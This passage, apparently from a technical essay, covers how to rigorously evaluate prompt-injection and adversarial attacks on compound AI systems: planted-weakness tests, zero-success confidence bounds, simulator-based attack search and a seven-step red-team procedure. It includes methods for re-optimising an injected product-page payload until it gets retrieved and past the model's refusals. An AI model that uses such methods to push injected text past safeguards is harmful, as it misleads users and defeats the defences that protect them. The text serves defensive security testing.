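1. Keep all of the classifier except its last layer.
2. Make many altered copies of the image, some with small changes and at least one with the largest change the attacker may make.
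3. Train a new last layer to give the slightly altered copies one label and the most altered copies another.
4. Run the original attack on this modified classifier.

The original image and its slightly altered copies have the same label, but a copy with the largest permitted change has a different one, so at least one permitted change is certain to change the label. If the attack can't find such a change, its failure against the original classifier is poor evidence that that classifier has no weakness.

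Zimmermann and colleagues required an attack to find a planted weakness on at least 95% of images. The attacks used in the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. One attack found the weakness only 4% of the time, and its evaluation code had allowed part of the network to change during the attack. With the code fixed and the number of steps raised from 20 to 75, the attack found the weakness every time, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

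Defences with a detector need a second test, because an attack can pass the basic one while ignoring the detector. In this second test, the attack has to find an image that the detector does flag. If it fails, that suggests the attack isn't taking the detector into account.

The planted weakness also has to be reasonably hard to find. Zimmermann and colleagues compare each attack with random guessing, using about the same number of queries. For one defence, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so even a flawed attack passed. If the weakness is too well hidden, a good attack can fail. The test also failed to flag an evaluation that aimed at the wrong label, because the modified classifier never makes the mistakes that exposed this error. Passing the test is therefore necessary for a reliable evaluation but doesn't guarantee one.

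### A planted weakness for a retrieval system

A similar test could work for a compound system. The following design is a proposal and would need its own validation.

To test retrieval, the tester takes a genuine product page that ranks third for a query and deletes sentences until it falls to thirtieth. Restoring those sentences would return the page to third, so a successful edit exists. The attack starts from the shortened page. It may add at least as much text as the tester deleted, and it receives the same feedback as in the real test. The tester records how often the page returns to the top five.

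To test generation, the tester trains a copy of the generator to recommend any product whose description mentions both a repair service and a delivery time. The attacker doesn't know this rule. Mentioning only one of the two should raise the product's score slightly, because even a good attack might fail if it had no partial progress to guide it.

The most important test combines the two. The tester writes a reference text that meets both conditions within the length limit and runs it through the whole system to confirm it works. The attack then gets its usual budget, alongside a baseline that makes the same number of random edits. Suppose the attack finds the retrieval weakness 96% of the time and the generation weakness 97% of the time, but satisfies both conditions only 10% of the time. This attack has trouble combining a strong payload with a close match to the query, so its failure on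 the real assistant would be weak evidence of security.

A planted weakness may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, and training it into the generator may change the generator's other behaviour. The tester should therefore try several kinds of planted weakness and use them only to reject weak attacks, because an attack that finds them may still miss natural weaknesses.

### The statistics of zero successes

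If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all n independent attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack's success rate is about 3/n, or 1% for 300 attempts. A system with a true rate of 1% isn't necessarily secure, because an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success.

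Suppose the logs show that only 20 of the tester's 300 pages reached the generator. The other 280 attempts give no information about how the generator would have responded, so the bound on success given exposure, meaning success once the generator has received the text, comes from the 20 alone.

| Texts that reached the model, with no success | 95% upper bound on success given exposure |
|---|---|
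| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 41 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 1% and 14% bounds are consistent, since 20/300 × 14% is about 0.9%. But the lower figure assumes that the retriever keeps excluding 93% of the pages. If a seller learned to get a page retrieved 90% of the time, the tester's data couldn't rule out a success rate as high as 13%. Even that estimate assumes that making the page easier to retrieve doesn't change how well its payload works.

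The rows for 4 and 41 show how much the faulty delivery in Shaw's audit matters. If four payloads are delivered and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be above 50%, whereas if 41 are delivered and none succeeds, it is probably below 7%.

If one in 15 attempts results in exposure, the tester would need about 4,500 live attempts to lower the upper bound on the success rate given exposure to 1%. A frozen-context test could reach the same bound with 300 attempts, but only for the contexts the tester chose.

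The formula also requires independent attempts. If the tester runs ten payloads 30 times each, and each payload either always works or never does, the 300 runs count as only ten attempts and the bound is 26%. Similarly, 300 steps of one optimiser count as a single search, because each step builds on the last.

Real attempts usually fall between these extremes. The *Technical Blog* of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes attacks with five different goals on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so some goals must have been much harder than others.

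A larger sample can't correct for a weak attack. The strongest existing attack CAISI tried succeeded 11% of the time, while one that its staff and British colleagues developed for this model reached 81%. More runs of the older attack would have measured its 11% success rate more precisely, but wouldn't have shown that another attack could reach 81%. The bound applies only to the mix of attacks the tester used.

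Comparing defences takes many cases too. Shaw calculated that a test would need 62 attack cases per defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in attack success from 60% to 35%. The benchmark had 43, so a useful defence could easily show no significant difference.

The same formula applies to the judge's errors. If people review 300 randomly chosen failures and find no missed success, then probably fewer than 1% of all recorded failures were really successes. Among 10,000 recorded failures, that could still leave almost a hundred missed successes.

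### Simulated and verified success

Running a full agent thousands of times is expensive, so testers often develop attacks on a simulator. *MIRROR* (Singh, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to predict how the target will respond, searches for promising attacks on this simulator, and replays the best on the real target, counting only those that succeed there. Text attacks are limited to eight queries to the target per case.

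Singh and colleagues report that success is often higher during the search than in the replay, even when the simulator and target are the same model, because outputs vary between runs. They warn that the gap may be much larger when the models differ, but they don't give a figure. A simulator can also wrongly predict that an attack will fail. The attack then never reaches the target, and the tester misses a success that a live test would have found. Replaying a random sample of the rejected attacks would show how often this happens.

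Even with the replay, some tests are not end to end. To simulate poisoned documents, Singh and colleagues add a fixed malicious passage to the context by hand, and the attack then optimises the user's query. The 47% success rate for this test therefore doesn't reflect how hard it is to get the passage retrieved.

Their results also show why testers should check whether an attack is new. TAP, the tree search also used in the product tests, succeeded 72% of the time on poisoned text, but only 6% after they excluded exact copies of attacks already in the benchmark. If a developer had trained a system to reject those known attacks, TAP's failure would mainly show that the system rejects the attacks it was trained on.

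### Can anyone test a complex system rigorously?

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) are pessimistic about research on attacks against language models. In research on images, the attacker could change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, and an attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. Attacks on language models have no comparable limit, and whether an output is harmful is often a matter of judgement. Companies also change their systems without announcement, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result. When an agent takes many steps, outsiders often can't see the intermediate outputs they would need to improve an attack.

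Rando and colleagues accept that layers of defence have protected users. They object that complexity and secrecy prevent rigorous, reproducible and adaptive tests, so apparent gains in safety may come with a loss of understanding. A system can become harder to attack on average while its worst weakness remains. They recommend that researchers seeking scientific understanding work on narrower, formally defined problems.

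Their argument about defining success is weaker for agents than for jailbreaks because, as they acknowledge, a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as sending an email, and ordinary software can check whether it was met. But their argument about hidden intermediate steps applies fully to agents.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), make the most developed case for the opposite approach in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They measure how much effort an attack takes and estimate how many real attackers would make that effort, rather than requiring that every attack fail.

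In one method, a red team tries to get an assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers each member obtains over time. A separate test measures how long it takes to get around account bans, and the developer adds this to the total time. A model then combines the result with estimates of how long people would be willing to keep trying. The example is about novices with less than $30,000.

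Suppose safeguards add three weeks of work and most such people give up after two (both figures are invented). The safeguards would then prevent much of the harm, even if a patient expert always got past them.

This method suits the misuse it describes, but it works less well for injected text, because an attacker can reuse one finished payload against many people. Banning accounts may slow a malicious user but not stop injections from a web page. Clymer and colleagues also have to assume that the red team is more capable than the attackers, and that the model behaves in the test as it does in use. If the red team stops making progress in its search, the safeguards will seem to delay attackers longer than they do.

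How much a second layer of defence helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks let only 1% through if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) found that the level combining defences was the hardest in a large trial, although some attackers still beat it. *STACK* (2025) cautions that tests using existing attacks may overestimate the robustness of layered systems, because few of those attacks target the layers together.

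Much of the dispute is about the purpose of testing. Clymer and colleagues want tests to inform a decision about releasing a product, while Rando and colleagues want them to produce knowledge that others can reproduce and build on. The objection about opacity also applies more to outsiders than to developers, who can keep a fixed version of the system, record every stage and give testers access. This would let a tester find out why a particular attack failed, though it wouldn't limit the variety of possible attacks.

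Official and industry guidance leans towards testing whole systems against realistic threats. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they are meant to stop, describe the safeguards, gather evidence with outside help, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence is sufficient. It accepts tests of individual safeguards as well as of the full set. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends evaluating both the system and its underlying model.

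### A test procedure

For a compound system, the checks fit together as follows:

1. Fix the threat model. For the shop, the attacker might be a seller who can edit one page, has a copy of the public embedding model and can question the assistant 1,000 times, but can't see its logs. If the tester uses the logs to improve an attack, the results should state that this gave the tester an advantage.
2. Test the test. Confirm that the payload can arrive, that the judge recognises a success carried out by hand, and that the attack works on an undefended version. Then see whether the optimiser can find a planted weakness.
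3. Log every stage. Save the system's version, the search query, the retrieved documents and their ranks, the full context, the tool calls, the filters' decisions and anything written to memory.
4. Run the same texts in a frozen context and end to end. If a text works only in the frozen context, look for the stage that removed or weakened it. If it works only end to end, compare the contexts, since the live documents may have helped the attack.
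5. Re-optimise against the stage that blocked the attack. If the retriever dropped the page, include its similarity score in the objective. If the model read the payload and refused, work on the payload while checking that the page still gets retrieved. Repeat when a different stage becomes the obstacle.
6. Repeat over fresh contexts and sessions. Develop the attack on one set of queries, documents and memories, and measure it on another. If the system has a memory, start some tests with an established user's history and continue them for several sessions after the injection.
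7. Report the budget and the exposure. Give the number of separate searches, queries and attempts, the computing and human time, and the number of attempts that passed each stage. Report different attacker goals separately, since an unwanted email and a stolen file aren't equally serious.

An invented example shows what the fifth step can add. The tester tuned the headphone page only for its effect on the generator in the first round, then also tuned it for retrieval in the second.

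| | Attempts | Reached the generator | Successes | Success given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 300 | 20 | 0 | 0%, upper bound 14% |
| Second round | 300 | 240 | 12 | 5% |

The generator may have been equally vulnerable in both rounds. If payloads that reached it had a 5% success rate from the start, the first round still had a 36% chance of recording no successes.
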